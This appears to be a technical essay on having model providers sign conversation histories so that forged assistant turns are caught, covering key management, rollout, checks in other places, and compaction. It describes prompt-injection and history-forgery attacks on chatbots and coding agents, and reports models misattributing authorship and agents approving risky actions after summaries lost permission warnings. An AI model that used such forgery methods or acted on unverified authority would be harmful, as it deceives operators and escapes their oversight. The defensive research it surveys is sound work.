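*The Envelope Layer* (Han, 2026) tested labels on malicious messages between agents. Strong "untrusted" labels lowered the share of attacks that got past the model's refusal by 56 to 61 percentage points. Weak labels achieved a quarter to a half of that reduction. The labels helped less when the attacker made the message look as if it came from the local user. Stored memories of earlier successes or failures changed the model's behaviour more than any label did, which is discouraging for a defence against invented history.

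In a pilot described in *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026), a small model answered 45 of 64 questions correctly. When the researchers added five contradictory summaries labelled with their source, it answered 32 correctly. Withholding the summaries kept the score at 45.

When Wang and colleagues supplied the start of Claude Opus 4.5's answer, the model flagged the text as foreign but still followed it in 28 per cent of cases. A provider would therefore have to train the model to act on the mark as well as notice it.

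The mark also has to be something a client can't write. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) points out that an attacker can copy ordinary text markers into their own input. The server should therefore insert a reserved token and make sure no client text can produce it. A stronger option is an architecture such as ASIDE, which gives instructions and data different representations from the first layer onwards. A provider could extend this idea to verified and unverified turns.

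Reserved tokens have little effect on a model before it is trained with them. *Same Bytes, Different Authority* (2026) compared models before and after instruction tuning, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. In every pair, the tuned model responded more strongly to the reserved tokens, probably because they appear in training only where a new turn really begins.

For provenance marks, the training data would need sets of conversations that differ only in the label. Suppose an earlier assistant turn says that the user has shown permission to delete a database. If the turn is verified, the model can take it as its own earlier statement, though it may still be wrong. If the turn is unverifiable, the model should ask for permission again. If the turn is labelled as a developer-written sample, the model should copy the format but not treat the content as something it has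 established. The data would also need many examples in which the unverified turns are harmless and the model responds normally, to avoid the excessive caution that Hu observed.

The unverified turns used in training should imitate the model's own style. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) found that models internally represented assistant-style text as their own output even when tags marked it as the user's. If the unverified turns were all in a different style, the model could learn to rely on style and ignore the mark that shows whether a turn was verified.

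A provider can also enforce part of the distinction outside the model. Shkolnikov (2026), in *Composable Trust for Language Models*, put an unmodified Gemma 4 model inside software that ranks inputs by source. The model then attributed facts from less trusted sources, instead of leaving them out, in 92 per cent of cases, up from 0. The software chose outside actions using only trusted inputs, so that choice didn't depend on the model respecting a label.

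### Removing the tag

If the API rejects invalid tags but accepts missing ones, someone who changes "Canberra" to "Sydney" can delete the tag, and the server will treat the turn like any other untagged text. This is a downgrade attack, in which the attacker avoids a protection by making the system fall back to a mode without it. Anthropic's check on reasoning has the same weakness, since an edited history passes once the client removes the reasoning blocks.

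The server must never treat a missing tag more leniently than one that fails verification. A required mode guarantees this, because the server then rejects any content in the assistant role that lacks a valid tag.

The setting that requires signatures has to be on the server. In AEX, Guan lets the client mark an attestation as required, and a service that can't provide one must return an error. That works because the client wants the protection. But when a client sends back a conversation history, the forger may be writing the request and would leave the flag out.

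A customer could switch on required mode for its own account to protect itself from users who edit a transcript in the browser and intruders who edit saved sessions. Changing the setting should need an administrator's login, so that malware with a stolen access key can't turn it off. But an account setting doesn't protect the provider from its own customers, because they can turn it off themselves.

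The provider has to require tags for a whole model. Anthropic already varies its reasoning check by model. It applies the check to Claude Fable 5.1 but exempts Mythos 5.1, which has the same capabilities and is open only to approved customers. A requirement for one model doesn't protect the others, so a provider would probably start with its most capable ones. The provider also has to enforce the rule on every route to the model, including batch requests and compaction.

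Declarations must not let callers bypass the signature requirement. Otherwise, a forger could delete the tag, label "Sydney" as developer-written and keep it in the assistant role. In required mode, the API could instead accept sample answers in a separate field and imported conversations as quoted documents. The forger could still send "Sydney" in either form, but the model would receive it as someone else's text. Safety researchers who use realistic invented turns would need an exemption, which the provider could grant to approved accounts.

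### Keys

Suppose a provider starts using a new HMAC key every month and keeps each old one for another 12 months to check existing tags. It then has about 13 keys at any time, which take up 416 bytes.

The provider distributes the new key to every region and waits until all of them have it before any server tags an answer with it. Otherwise a server in Tokyo might receive a tag from Frankfurt that it can't check. An attacker can invent key identifiers to make servers search for keys that don't exist, so Guan recommends limiting how often a verifier looks up unknown identifiers.

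Sessions can outlast these keys. In required mode with full-prefix tags, checking the newest tag also verifies the earlier answers, so the server needs only the key for that tag. A session would expire 12 months after its last answer, even if its first answer was several years old.

If a developer resubmits a conversation after 18 months and the signing key has expired, the server should report an expired key instead of a failed check. The developer could then submit the old conversation as an unverifiable document. Keeping HMAC keys for longer would prevent these expiry errors, but anyone who steals an old key can use it to forge turns until the provider deletes it. Ed25519 is better for long-lived sessions because the provider can delete the private key after a month and keep the public key for years.

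When a key leaks, the provider has to revoke it, and every tag made with it fails. Changing keys monthly limits the loss to one month's answers. After a leak, the server also has to go back to checking the tag on every turn instead of only the newest, because it may have accepted a forged turn under the leaked key and then tagged the next answer with a key that is still valid.

A provider may also want to revoke an account without changing any keys. Anthropic can leave out reasoning that another account produced if that account is no longer in good standing, and the request still succeeds. A provider that lets linked accounts share histories could apply the same check to visible answers, but it would have to reject or mark answers from revoked accounts instead of silently removing them.

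Cloud resellers complicate accounts and keys. Customers can use Claude through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and Anthropic defines an account differently on each platform. An account is the customer's organisation on Anthropic's own API, an AWS account on Amazon Bedrock, and a project on the Google-managed version. Anthropic automatically links accounts that belong to the same parent organisation on a platform. A specification for signed histories needs similar definitions, or a company could lose its verified history by moving a project between departments.

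If all these platforms shared an HMAC key, each could forge the others' tags. Separate HMAC keys would prevent that, but a conversation could no longer move between platforms. With Ed25519, each platform could sign with its own private key and check the others' tags with their public keys.

### What the client receives

The following response is an illustration, not any provider's format:

```
{
  "conversation": "c_7Qm2xV9kTz",
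  "message": {
    "role": "assistant",
    "content": "Canberra",
    "provenance": {
      "label": "verified",
      "version": 1,
      "model": "example-model-1",
      "key_id": "2026-12",
      "check_until": "2027-12-31",
      "tag": "q3Vx0mB7cT1rJkE9uYwPz5sLhNf2aGdKo8iRtWvXy4M="
    }
  }
}
```

The client sends the message back unchanged. The label is for people and software that read the transcript, and the server recomputes the label on every request. The response doesn't need to include the account or the message's position, because the server can determine both from the next request.

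Errors need to be just as specific. Anthropic's errors identify the failing message and block and suggest a remedy, but Anthropic warns developers not to write code that depends on the explanation's wording, which may change. A separate field with a fixed code would let software identify the error reliably. *aiAuthZ* has a structured reason for each kind of failure, and Guan distinguishes between a missing attestation, an unavailable key and tampering.

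Suppose someone edits message 3 in the six-message conversation, where the person asks for Australia's largest city. With full-prefix tags, message 2 passes and message 4 fails. An error might look like this, again as an illustration:

```
{
  "error": {
    "type": "history_verification_failed",
    "reason": "tag_mismatch",
    "failed_position": 4,
    "last_verified_position": 2,
    "retry_unchanged": false,
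    "message": "Message 3 or 4 has changed. Restore both from your saved copy."
  }
}
```

A separate 32-byte digest of each message would let the server identify which one changed. The details in the error don't help a forger create a tag, provided the error never includes the correct tag.

### A staged introduction

A provider that enforced signed histories overnight would reject every conversation that began before it issued tags, and every client that discards unfamiliar fields. It could introduce them in four stages:

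1. **Issue tags.** The server adds them to all responses but doesn't check them, so that active sessions gradually acquire them.
2. **Log failures.** The server checks returned histories and records the reason for each failure, without changing its answer.
3. **Warn.** The request still succeeds, but the response lists the messages that would fail. Customers can switch on enforcement to test their software.
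4. **Enforce.** The server applies required mode to new accounts, then to new models for everyone.

Anthropic phased in its reasoning check in much the same way, starting with new accounts because it saw the highest concentration of abuse there.

If enforcement starts with new accounts, the developers who need to fix problems may not see them. Anthropic warned makers of developer tools that their own accounts were probably old, so their customers would see the error first. It advised the toolmakers to turn on enforcement and test before release. OpenRouter, a gateway, suggests that developers use the drop setting and log the API's reports to find where their software edits transcripts.

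The provider should use the logs from the second stage to decide when to begin enforcement. If most failures come from one popular harness that trims old messages, the provider needs to offer a supported way to trim them before enforcement begins. It should also be able to return quickly to the warning stage if its own checks break, as Anthropic's did in January. During such an outage, it could still refuse risky tool calls in sessions it can't verify.

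## Why checks outside the provider are weaker

A company that builds on a model can check conversation histories itself, without waiting for the provider to sign responses. It can run the check on the user's machine or on its own server, or ask the model whether its earlier answers look genuine. Such a check can work well, but only if the forger can't get any key it uses or reach the model by another route.

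### On the user's machine

Coding agents save their sessions on the developer's disk so that the developer can resume work later. Figueroa and Eddings (2026) found that agents such as Claude Code and Codex resume from an edited session file as if it were accurate. In *Your AI Agent Has a Memory Problem*, written for 0DIN, which pays researchers to find security flaws in AI systems, they recommend making session files tamper-evident with hashes and cryptographic signatures, and recording where each piece of context came from.

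A harness could use HMAC to check its session files for changes. On installation, it would create a random key and save it in the operating system's password store. It would then compute a tag over the session file after every turn and recompute the tag when the developer resumes the session. If someone has changed "Canberra" to "Sydney" in a backup, or in a folder synced between two laptops, the tags will differ and the harness can stop before it sends anything to the provider.

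This protects a developer who wants the history to be genuine, as long as the intruder can reach the file but not the key. In a test by Giovanny and colleagues, a hash check caught none of 20 alterations when the attacker could also replace the saved digest. A secret key is harder to get around, but malware that runs under the developer's own account can usually read whatever the harness can read. Keeping the key in a security chip prevents malware from reading it, but the chip will still compute a tag for any program allowed to use it, which may include the malware. A stronger option is to send each digest to a separate server that accepts new entries and never changes old ones.

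The developer can get around any local check by removing it, computing a new tag for an edited file, or skipping the harness and calling the API with their own access key. The provider receives an ordinary request and can't tell whether any check ran. It could put a secret in its official harness to mark requests that passed the check, but then every user would have a copy of the secret.

Figueroa and Eddings also suggest defending against forgery by turning on the signature fields that already accompany Claude's reasoning in session files. A harness can't do this alone. If the fields use authenticated encryption, as Green's tests suggest, only Anthropic has the key to check them. The fields also cover only the reasoning, so an intruder could still change the visible answer.

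### On the application's server

An application's server is a better place for a check because the application's users normally can't reach the key. The server uses the key to tag each answer before sending it to the browser. When the answer comes back, the server checks the tag before calling the provider. A user who changes "Canberra" to "Sydney" in the browser can't make a matching tag, and has no access key to call the provider directly.

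Many developers leave this check out. *When AI Meets the Web* examined 17 plugins that add a chatbot to a website, installing each one on a test site and inspecting its network traffic. A search of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, found 10,417 sites using the plugins in August 2024 and 17,474 in April 2025. Nine of the plugins kept the conversation on a server or in an open connection. The other eight, used on about 8,000 sites, had the browser send the history with every message and never verified it.

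To measure the effect, the researchers simulated a shop's chatbot with 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. In one test, a visitor tried to get the chatbot to write computer code, at the shop's expense. The visitor's manipulative text appeared either in an ordinary user message or in a forged assistant turn, with ten runs for each model and set of instructions:

| The shop's instructions to the chatbot | Success with a user message | Success with a forged assistant turn |
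|---|---|---|
| Act as a sales agent | 10% | 59% |
| Also refuse tasks outside that role | 0% | 38% |
| Also refuse to write code | 0% | 15% |

The researchers also tested 300 live sites that used the most popular plugin. Asking a chatbot directly for its hidden instructions worked 1 per cent of the time, and adding a forged assistant turn to the history raised that to 55 per cent. They estimated that forging made attacks three to eight times as effective overall.

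The models date from 2024 and 2025, so today's rates may differ considerably. Forgery also made less difference for some goals. When the visitor tried to make the chatbot misuse a connected messaging tool, ordinary user messages succeeded in 37 to 38 per cent of runs, compared with 48 to 71 per cent for forged assistant turns. A history check would not stop the attacks that use ordinary user messages.

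The researchers recommend keeping the history on the website's server or using the model provider's stored conversations. Alternatively, the plugin can sign genuine messages with a secret that never leaves the server, but it would also have to bind the signatures to the conversation.

They reported the flaw to all eight plugin makers in October 2024. The maker of the most popular plugin, which accounted for about half the affected sites, moved the history to its server by December. The maker of the second most popular replied that some customers' workflows depend on editing messages. Its plugin now logs a warning when it detects a forged message, but still accepts the message. The other six makers had not fixed the flaw when the paper came out.

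A serious weakness of checks on application servers is that each developer has to build one, and many of the developers in the study were small teams or individuals. The flaw went unnoticed for nearly two years, although security researchers had catalogued more than ten ordinary web vulnerabilities in each of the two most popular WordPress plugins. None of the eight affected plugins showed forged messages in the site owner's dashboard, so owners had little chance of noticing either. A provider that checked histories itself could protect all these sites at once.

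A check on the website's server also works only if visitors have to go through that server. One of the eight plugins, used on more than 130 sites, called the model provider directly from the visitor's browser, which exposed the site's access key. A visitor who copied that key could send the provider any history they liked, as an API customer can.

The server also has to identify whose conversation it is checking. Ridley (2026) explains in *LLMMarshal* that popular libraries for building chatbots leave this to the developer. A tutorial for LangChain, one of the most widely used, keeps the history in a single list. A developer who copies that code into a public website puts every visitor into the same conversation. Signing the history wouldn't reveal the mistake, because the server would have built the mixed-up history and its signature would be valid.

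### Testing a check on stored histories

An application that keeps conversations on its own server still has to protect them from anyone who breaks into the database. In the most systematic study of the three locations so far, Giovanny and colleagues ran the same attacks against eight families of defences, in a total of 3,249 sessions.

A standard session had 15 turns. The first four were ordinary conversation, the fifth introduced a false claim, and the remaining ten showed whether the model adopted it. The test software simulated a break-in by rewriting one of the model's earlier answers in the saved history before the digest check ran.

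The digest check caught all 126 alterations with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and all 126 with GPT-5.4 Mini, and it raised no alarms in 600 clean sessions. In a smaller test, two more complex designs also caught every altered history. One signs every change to the history, and the other records digests in a ledger. The plain digest check also caught all 40 alterations to memories that one agent passed to another.

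These perfect scores are unsurprising. Any change to the history changes the digest, so the check should catch every alteration, whichever model is used. A real harness that reformatted its messages would also cause false alarms unless it used a canonical form.

The four classic pattern-based filters raised false alarms in 35 to 50 per cent of clean sessions because phrases such as "peer-reviewed" also occur in harmless conversation. Each filter was tested on only 20 clean sessions, so the true rates could be anywhere from about 18 to 70 per cent. The same filters flagged the altered answer only 10 per cent of the time at the turn where it first appeared.

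The checks raised an alarm in 71 of 240 sessions with an altered history (30 per cent) and in 33 of 80 clean ones (41 per cent), so an alarm was no evidence of tampering. This makes sense because a rewritten answer can look like any other, with nothing in its wording to show that someone changed it.

It is less clear how much harm the digest check prevented. In the standard sessions, the models rarely adopted a false claim from an altered history even without a defence. Gemini did so in 0.1 to 3.6 per cent of turns, depending on the type of alteration, and GLM-4.5-Air in 2.5 to 5.6 per cent. For one type, GLM's rate was 2.5 per cent without the check and 2.7 per cent with it. The check had removed the altered history, but the next question in the test repeated the false claim.

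A separate benchmark of attacks on agents' memories gives better evidence that the digest check helps. The check cut the share of successful attacks from 77 to 37 per cent. It raised an alarm in 21 of the 35 cases, and the other 14 didn't involve a change to stored history.

The researchers set a limit of 5 per cent for added delay, but with the check, the median turn took 11.6 per cent longer on Gemini and 13.8 per cent longer on GLM. Hashing takes microseconds, so it can't explain the difference, which was more than three seconds on GLM. The runs without the check repeated prompts that the services had already processed that day, so caching may have made them faster.

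Giovanny and colleagues assume that the orchestrator, the software that assembles each request and stores the digests, is honest. They state that no defence of this kind can help if it is malicious. The assumption is sensible for a company protecting its own database, but a provider can't make it, because the orchestrator belongs to the customer, who may be the forger.

### In the model itself

Asking the model whether it wrote a response requires no key and no API change. But without a key, this check can test only whether the text resembles what the model would write, and a forger can imitate that.

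Wang and colleagues tested such imitation with their everyday either-or questions. Claude Opus 4.5 had a consistent preference on 652 of them. The researchers inserted text against that preference and asked Opus whether its earlier content was genuine. In a second version, they based the inserted text on five samples of Opus's own answers:

| Where the researchers inserted text | Share flagged | Share flagged when the text imitated Opus's answers |
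|---|---|---|
| In the reasoning before an answer | 34% | 6% |
| At the start of an answer | 35% | 0% |
| As a complete earlier answer | 9% | 0% |

The last row, which corresponds to a forged transcript, has the lowest rates. The drop in the right-hand column is especially worrying because an API customer can use every answer the model has given them as a sample. Four of the other seven models almost never flagged an insertion anywhere.

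Even the 34 per cent for reasoning probably overstates Opus's ability. Anthropic's API doesn't let clients write Claude's hidden reasoning, so the researchers put the reasoning in the visible answer between special tags. When Opus explained why it had flagged such a passage, it cited the unusual structure 97 per cent of the time.

For complete earlier answers, Opus mostly cited an unfamiliar voice or a contradiction with its current view. It might catch a forged turn that names Sydney as the capital of Australia, because that contradicts its training data. It would have no such clue if the forged turn stated that the user had already proved they were allowed to delete a database.

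Opus got better at telling whether its earlier answers had been altered when Wang and colleagues let it reason first or described in detail how someone might insert text. Its balanced accuracy (the average of its success rates on altered and genuine text) rose from near the 50 per cent expected from guessing to between 69 and 72 per cent. But warnings can also make a model doubt its own work. After a warning in the system prompt, Opus went against its own genuine earlier answer in 12 per cent of unaltered conversations, up from 1 per cent.

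Opus raised no false alarms under the standard question, but with a sample of about 650, the true rate could be as high as roughly 0.5 per cent. Suppose a provider asked the question in a million conversations, of which 1,000 contained a forged earlier answer. At a detection rate of 9 per cent, it would catch 90 forgeries and might also raise as many as 4,600 false alarms. The other 910 forgeries would get through, whereas a forger has practically no chance of guessing a valid tag.

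#### The 88 per cent figure

Opus appeared to do much better in another experiment by Wang and colleagues. They showed models synthetic transcripts in which an AI agent did something seriously wrong, such as sabotaging research, and asked each model whether it had produced the earlier messages. Opus 4.5 answered no in 88 per cent of cases.

This result has no control. A control would require genuine transcripts in which Opus itself behaved that badly, which are hard to obtain. Without them, nobody can tell whether Opus recognised that it hadn't written the text or would have disowned any misconduct, including its own.

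Another test gives some reason to suspect the latter. The researchers inserted reasoning that argued for objectionable answers to questions about ethics and AI behaviour. Opus returned to its usual position 87 per cent of the time, compared with 49 per cent for everyday questions, but its balanced accuracy in identifying the insertion was only 53 per cent, down from 67. It could reject a bad argument without realising that someone else had written it. When it objected, it blamed the question or treated the inserted text as its own mistake.

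#### Formatting and other cues

Results on harmless transcripts varied with the task and the wording of the question. On programming tasks, Opus 4.5 reached a balanced accuracy of 80 per cent with one wording and 52 per cent with another. With the first wording, it scored 52 per cent on ordinary chats. GPT-5.2, given that same wording, did better on chats (74 per cent) than on programming tasks (41 per cent).

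Some of the apparent skill at attribution came from incidental formatting. Removing hidden tags that the testing software had left in some messages shifted Opus 4.5's attributions of the chat transcripts by 24 percentage points. A forger who copied the right formatting would not leave this clue, and a legitimate harness that changed the formatting could make genuine answers look as if they came from elsewhere.

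Success also misled Gemini and GPT-5.2, which were more likely to claim programming work as their own when it had succeeded. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro said "I remember the whole thinking process" about a bug fix that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had written.

#### Newer models and internal signals

In a more controlled test, Wang and colleagues gave 14 models the same conversations, some with one assistant turn replaced. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, rating a randomly chosen replacement as more suspicious than a randomly chosen original about 80 per cent of the time. Anthropic has since released several more capable models.

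There is some reason to expect larger models to be better at recognising their own text. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026) looked for signs of recognition in models' predictions instead of asking the models. They measured entropy, which is low when a model is nearly certain of the next token and high when many tokens seem plausible. They gave each of five models answers to the same 20 prompts, some its own and some from the other four. Every model had its lowest entropy on its own text. The effect was essentially absent in models with about 2 billion parameters and largest in those with about 70 billion.

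The models could also report inserted text when asked, but they used a different internal mechanism to do so. When a model says it wrote something, its answer may therefore not reflect information contained in its predictions. A provider could try to measure this information on its own servers without asking the model.

Judging a turn by how likely its words are would still be a statistical guess, because genuine answers sometimes contain unlikely words and a forger can choose likely ones. The signal might help a provider decide which untagged turns to examine more closely, but it couldn't replace a tag.

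Someone also has to ask the model about its history or take the measurement. If the customer is the forger, they write the request and have no reason to ask. Only the provider can make sure the check runs, and a provider willing to add a step to every request could verify a tag instead.

### Which forgers each check stops

The table compares the three locations with a tag that the provider requires on every assistant turn and computes over the full prefix. It covers only whether a forged assistant turn reaches the model unnoticed.

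| Forger | Check on the user's machine | Check on the application's server | The model's judgement | Provider's tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| API customer | Doesn't stop | Doesn't stop | Unreliable | Stops |
| End user of an application | Doesn't stop | Stops | Unreliable | Stops |
| Intruder who can edit only the saved session | Stops | Stops | Unreliable | Stops |
| Intruder who has also stolen the application's keys | Doesn't stop | Doesn't stop | Unreliable | Stops |
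| Gateway | Doesn't stop | Doesn't stop | Unreliable | Stops |

The gateway defeats the first two checks because it handles the conversation after they have run. If it changes "Canberra" to "Sydney" in a history on its way to the provider, the application has already approved the original. If it changes the answer on its way back, the application tags and saves "Sydney", and later accepts it as genuine even though the model never gave that answer.

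An application still needs its own check even if the provider signs everything. All visitors to a website normally share the site's account with the provider. If one visitor obtains another's conversation and sends it back complete and unaltered, every provider tag is valid and the account matches. Only the application can detect that the conversation belongs to someone else.

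## Practical obstacles for harness developers

A harness rarely sends a conversation back exactly as it received it. It cuts long tool results, removes passwords, replaces old messages with a summary, and converts the rest for another company's model. The server can't distinguish these legitimate edits from a forger's. The legitimate edits cause the most trouble under a strict check, which requires a tag on every assistant turn and computes each tag over the entire conversation up to that point.

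Developers disagree about how hard it is to keep a history consistent. Ronacher (2025), in *LLM APIs are a Synchronization Problem*, argues that the client and provider each hold part of a conversation's state, some of it hidden, and that the APIs offer hardly any way to resynchronise the two after a failure. Zechner (2025), who develops the coding agent Pi, replied in *Armin is wrong and here's why* that there is nothing to synchronise. He compares an encrypted reasoning block to a browser cookie, which the client stores and sends back without interpreting it. If the session moves to another provider, he argues, the developer drops the blocks and loses only some reasoning.

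This works for reasoning because developers don't need to edit it and can usually do without it. Signed histories would extend the same rule to visible answers, which Zechner says developers can modify. Any local edit could then put the client and server out of sync, which is the problem Ronacher describes.

The most general remedy is for the provider to make the edit. The client sends the original history and describes the change. The server verifies the original, applies the change, and returns new tags for what remains. This re-tagging keeps the API stateless, but the provider has to decide which edits to allow.

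### Compaction

An agent that runs long enough fills its context window, the maximum amount of text a model can process at once. At four bytes per token, the 200-turn session is about 400,000 tokens, the whole window of GPT-5.3-Codex. Before the window is full, the harness uses a model to summarise the conversation, discards the original messages, and continues from the summary.

Agents may compact their conversation history many times in one task. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) ran four models on long programming and research tasks in the OpenCode harness. With compaction set to start at 160,000 tokens, the GPT models compacted 15 to 28 times per run on average.

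A harness can replace the whole history with a summary in a user message, which needs no tag. This passes even a strict check, because no assistant turns are left to verify. But some harnesses keep the most recent turns word for word so that the agent can continue where it left off. If a harness summarises turns 1 to 190 and keeps the last ten, all ten tags fail, because they cover the messages that the summary replaced.

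With re-tagging, the client would send the full history and ask the server to summarise the first 190 turns. The server would check the newest tag, have the model write the summary, start a new chain of digests from that summary, and return ten new tags totalling 440 characters.

According to Anthropic's *Compaction overview*, when a summary replaces earlier turns, the turns that the client keeps can retain their reasoning, under certain conditions, if the API wrote the summary on request. Their reasoning fails the prefix check if the harness wrote the summary. Anthropic expects client-side compaction to be the most common reason for developers to change their software. OpenAI's API returns its summary as an encrypted item, which OpenAI describes as opaque, and the client sends it back.

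A harness that replaces a long conversation with a summary can't sign the summary itself because it doesn't have the provider's key. It can ask the provider's model to write the summary, and the provider would tag it like any other answer. But that tag covers the long conversation the harness is about to discard, so it fails verification in the new, shorter one. The provider couldn't safely relax the check for summaries, because a customer could paste an invented conversation into a user message, ask for a summary, and get a tag on the result.

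Even a summary that the provider writes and signs can be false if the customer controls the prompt. Anthropic lets customers replace its default summarisation prompt, for example when the default omits something they need, and a customer could use the replacement to request a false statement. To prevent this, the provider would have to generate any summary it labels as verified with a prompt that customers cannot change.

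### Errors in a signed summary

A tag on a summary can show that the provider's model wrote it, but not that it is accurate. Summaries often omit rules. In one of Salle and colleagues' tests, agents had to rebuild a program without copying the original, wrapping it in new code, or using the internet. These three rules appeared only in the first message. On average, the first summary omitted about one of them, and by the tenth summary about two were missing. In records of real coding sessions, summaries dropped instructions about how to work or what to leave alone about six times as often as descriptions of what to build.

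Developers may not notice these omissions. For the models with million-token windows, earlier compaction had no measurable effect on task scores, probably because an agent can reread its own files. *Slipstream* (2026) describes a real coding session in which an agent had finished editing one file and was supposed to leave another untouched. After compaction, it removed a function everywhere, which broke the code.

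Summaries can also add things that never happened. Min and Chen (2026), in *Prune the Summary, Not the History*, checked whether each entry in 667 summaries from the summariser in OpenClaw, a popular agent, had a source in the tool outputs or the previous summary. At most 3.4 per cent of exact identifiers had no source, compared with up to 67.7 per cent of open to-do items. In one task, the user wanted to send a friend some film titles "as per their request". The summary listed sending the film list as a next step, and the agent sent every title it had found, including some that the friend hadn't asked for.

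In 29 of 35 failed runs, the action that caused the failure carried out a summary entry, and the tool outputs supported only 4 of those entries. These counts don't prove that the runs would otherwise have succeeded, but deleting unsupported entries raised the share of tasks that agents solved in all three attempts by 2.1 to 8.9 per cent, depending on the model and benchmark.

*Compaction as Epistemic Failure* (2026) documents a related fault in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. When a command timed out, summaries recorded its partial output as a confirmed result, and the agent relied on it in later sessions without checking.

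Mistakes about permission are more dangerous. Hu gave summarisers notes saying that an action was authorised, with a warning that nobody had verified this. The summarisers dropped the warning in 10 to 13 per cent of cases, and tools that compress notes for an agent's memory dropped it in 36 to 90 per cent. After notes went through both steps, three models approved 57 to 81 per cent of risky actions, compared with at most 5 per cent when the warning was intact. With a better summariser, the warning's wording survived 98 per cent of the time, but two models still approved 43 to 48 per cent of risky actions. In some of those summaries, the warning no longer appeared next to the claim it qualified. Hu used mostly small open models, so the rates for today's best models could be much lower.

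Some harnesses merge the record of who wrote each message into the text before they summarise it. Dabirsiaghi (2026), in *Compaction Laundering*, tested the summarisation code and prompts of nine coding agents. Five of them, including OpenCode and Cline, convert the conversation into plain text with written labels for each speaker. Text from a file or web page then passed for a user instruction in 87 to 100 per cent of tests. This never happened with the four agents that kept each message's role as separate data. A provider can keep the roles separate for every customer, which is a good argument for having it write the summaries.

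A signed summary is harder to correct than an unsigned one. Deleting unsupported entries, as Min and Chen did, would invalidate the tag, and if the summary is encrypted, the developer can't read it. The provider would have to remove such entries before signing. It could also keep permissions in separate fields with their verification status, as Hu recommends, and copy the user's rules word for word.

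### Shortening tool output

A test run can print thousands of lines, most of which the model doesn't need for long. Salle and colleagues tried a method that keeps the most recent 40,000 tokens of tool output and replaces older results with a short placeholder. Scores on their research task stayed close to those with summaries alone. But under a strict check, replacing an old result invalidates every response after it.

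The simplest remedy is to shorten the output before first sending it, so that the tags cover the short version. If the model needs the full output at first, the provider can remove it later. Anthropic's *Context editing* describes a feature that clears old tool results on the server before the prompt reaches Claude. The client can keep sending the complete history, and the server could verify it before shortening anything.

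This doesn't reduce the upload. Sending digests in place of old results would cut most of the transcript's length in the 200-turn session.

### Removing secrets and changing instructions

A user may paste a password into a chat, or a tool may print one. If the harness then removes it from the saved history, every later tag fails verification. Anthropic tells developers to remove every thinking block that follows the secret's first appearance. Applying the same rule to visible answers could delete most of a conversation.

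The rule makes sense for reasoning, which may contain another copy of the secret. Some of the personal data that Panfilov and colleagues recovered came from logs that developers had tried to clean, but the developers couldn't see the copies inside the encrypted blocks.

Replacing the message with a plain digest would let someone recover a short secret, such as a PIN, by hashing guesses. The client could prevent this by including a long random value in the message before the server first hashes it, then deleting that value along with the text.

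Re-tagging works here too. The server could verify the original, replace the password with a marker that the model can see, and return new tags. It shouldn't allow deletions without a marker, because removing "not" from "do not delete the database" reverses the instruction.

Harnesses also change their instructions during a session, for example to update the date or add a tool. Developers can avoid breaking tags by appending the change instead of editing the start of the conversation. Anthropic's *Mid-conversation system messages and tool changes* explains how to add a system message at the point where it should take effect.

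Many developers already have a financial reason to leave earlier messages unchanged. Providers charge less for input they have recently processed, but only if it appears unchanged at the start of the new request. Anthropic says Claude Code therefore puts the content that changes least at the start of each request and adds new content at the end. A harness built for caching already avoids many of the edits that would invalidate a tag. A failed check is more serious than a cache miss, though, because it can stop the session rather than just increase its cost.

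### Branches, retries and interrupted answers

Users often go back to an earlier message and try something else, and agents retry after errors. Full-prefix tags work in both cases, but they don't work when branches are merged. To bring an answer from one branch into another, the harness can quote it in a user message. If a main agent gives part of a task to a second agent, the result normally returns as tool output, which needs no tag.

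Interrupted answers are harder to handle because the tag arrives with the last chunk of a streamed answer. If the user presses the stop button or the connection fails, the harness has text without a tag. It can discard the fragment or quote it in the next user message. But a coding agent may already have run a command from the unfinished answer, and discarding the fragment would remove the record of that command. The provider could send a temporary tag after each complete tool call, much as Guan's protocol sends checkpoints to clients that verify a stream.

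### Changing models and providers

Developers switch to cheaper models for easy steps, and some harnesses switch automatically when a model refuses a request or is overloaded. Anthropic advises developers to keep sending the whole conversation after a switch. Any reasoning that the new model can't use becomes available again when the harness switches back to the original model, unless the harness has deleted it. Visible answers would still pass verification after a switch if the provider accepted tags from all its own models.

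There is an exception, because some Claude models don't accept system messages in the middle of a conversation. Anthropic tells developers to leave those messages out of requests to such a model and to restore them afterwards. A full-prefix tag on that model's answer would cover the shortened history, so it would fail verification once the messages were restored. To avoid this, the server would have to leave the messages out itself.

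Moving a conversation to another provider invalidates every MAC in it. Reasoning blocks already have this problem. In a user report, *API Error 400*, a session failed with an invalid-signature error after the user switched from a model made by MiniMax, a Chinese company, to Claude Sonnet. The user didn't identify the cause, but the harness may have sent MiniMax's reasoning to Anthropic. If so, dropping that reasoning would fix the error, but a harness couldn't drop the visible answers without destroying the conversation.

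If the harness adds another company's turn at the end of the history, Claude's earlier reasoning remains valid. With signed histories, Claude's next tag would cover the imported text but would show only that the text was present, not who wrote it.

Google provides a placeholder that skips the signature check for imported function calls, and also allows it for calls that the client's own code made. Software from Vybestack (2025) adds the placeholder automatically whenever a function call in the current turn has no signature.

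Using the placeholder is a reasonable choice for a developer because a lost signature no longer stops the session. But the server can't tell whether a call with the placeholder is a genuine call that lost its signature, an imported call or a forgery. This does Google little harm, since it uses the signatures mainly to preserve the model's reasoning. A provider that wants to authenticate its answers would have to label such turns instead.

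### Resuming an old session

A developer may return to a session after several months, when the signing key has expired and the provider can no longer verify the history's tags. To prevent this, the harness could send the history back for new tags while the old key is still valid.

Updates to the harness are probably a more common obstacle. If the new version has a different system prompt or tool list, every earlier response fails verification, because its tag covers the old prompt and tools. The harness should therefore save the original prompt and tools with each session, send them unchanged, and append the differences.

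Ronacher wants developers to be able to replay a conversation from their own copy if the provider deletes its version. A signed history allows this for as long as the provider can check the tags. Sessions that predate signing have no tags, so the harness would have to submit them as quoted documents or summarise them.

### Accidental changes

Software can also change a history without the developer's knowledge:

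| Accidental change | Effect on the check | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| A database changes the order of a message's fields | None if the server uses a canonical form | None needed |
| A database normalises accented characters or trims blank lines | The tag no longer matches | Store the exact text |
| A software library discards fields it doesn't recognise | The tag may be missing | Save the provider's original response |
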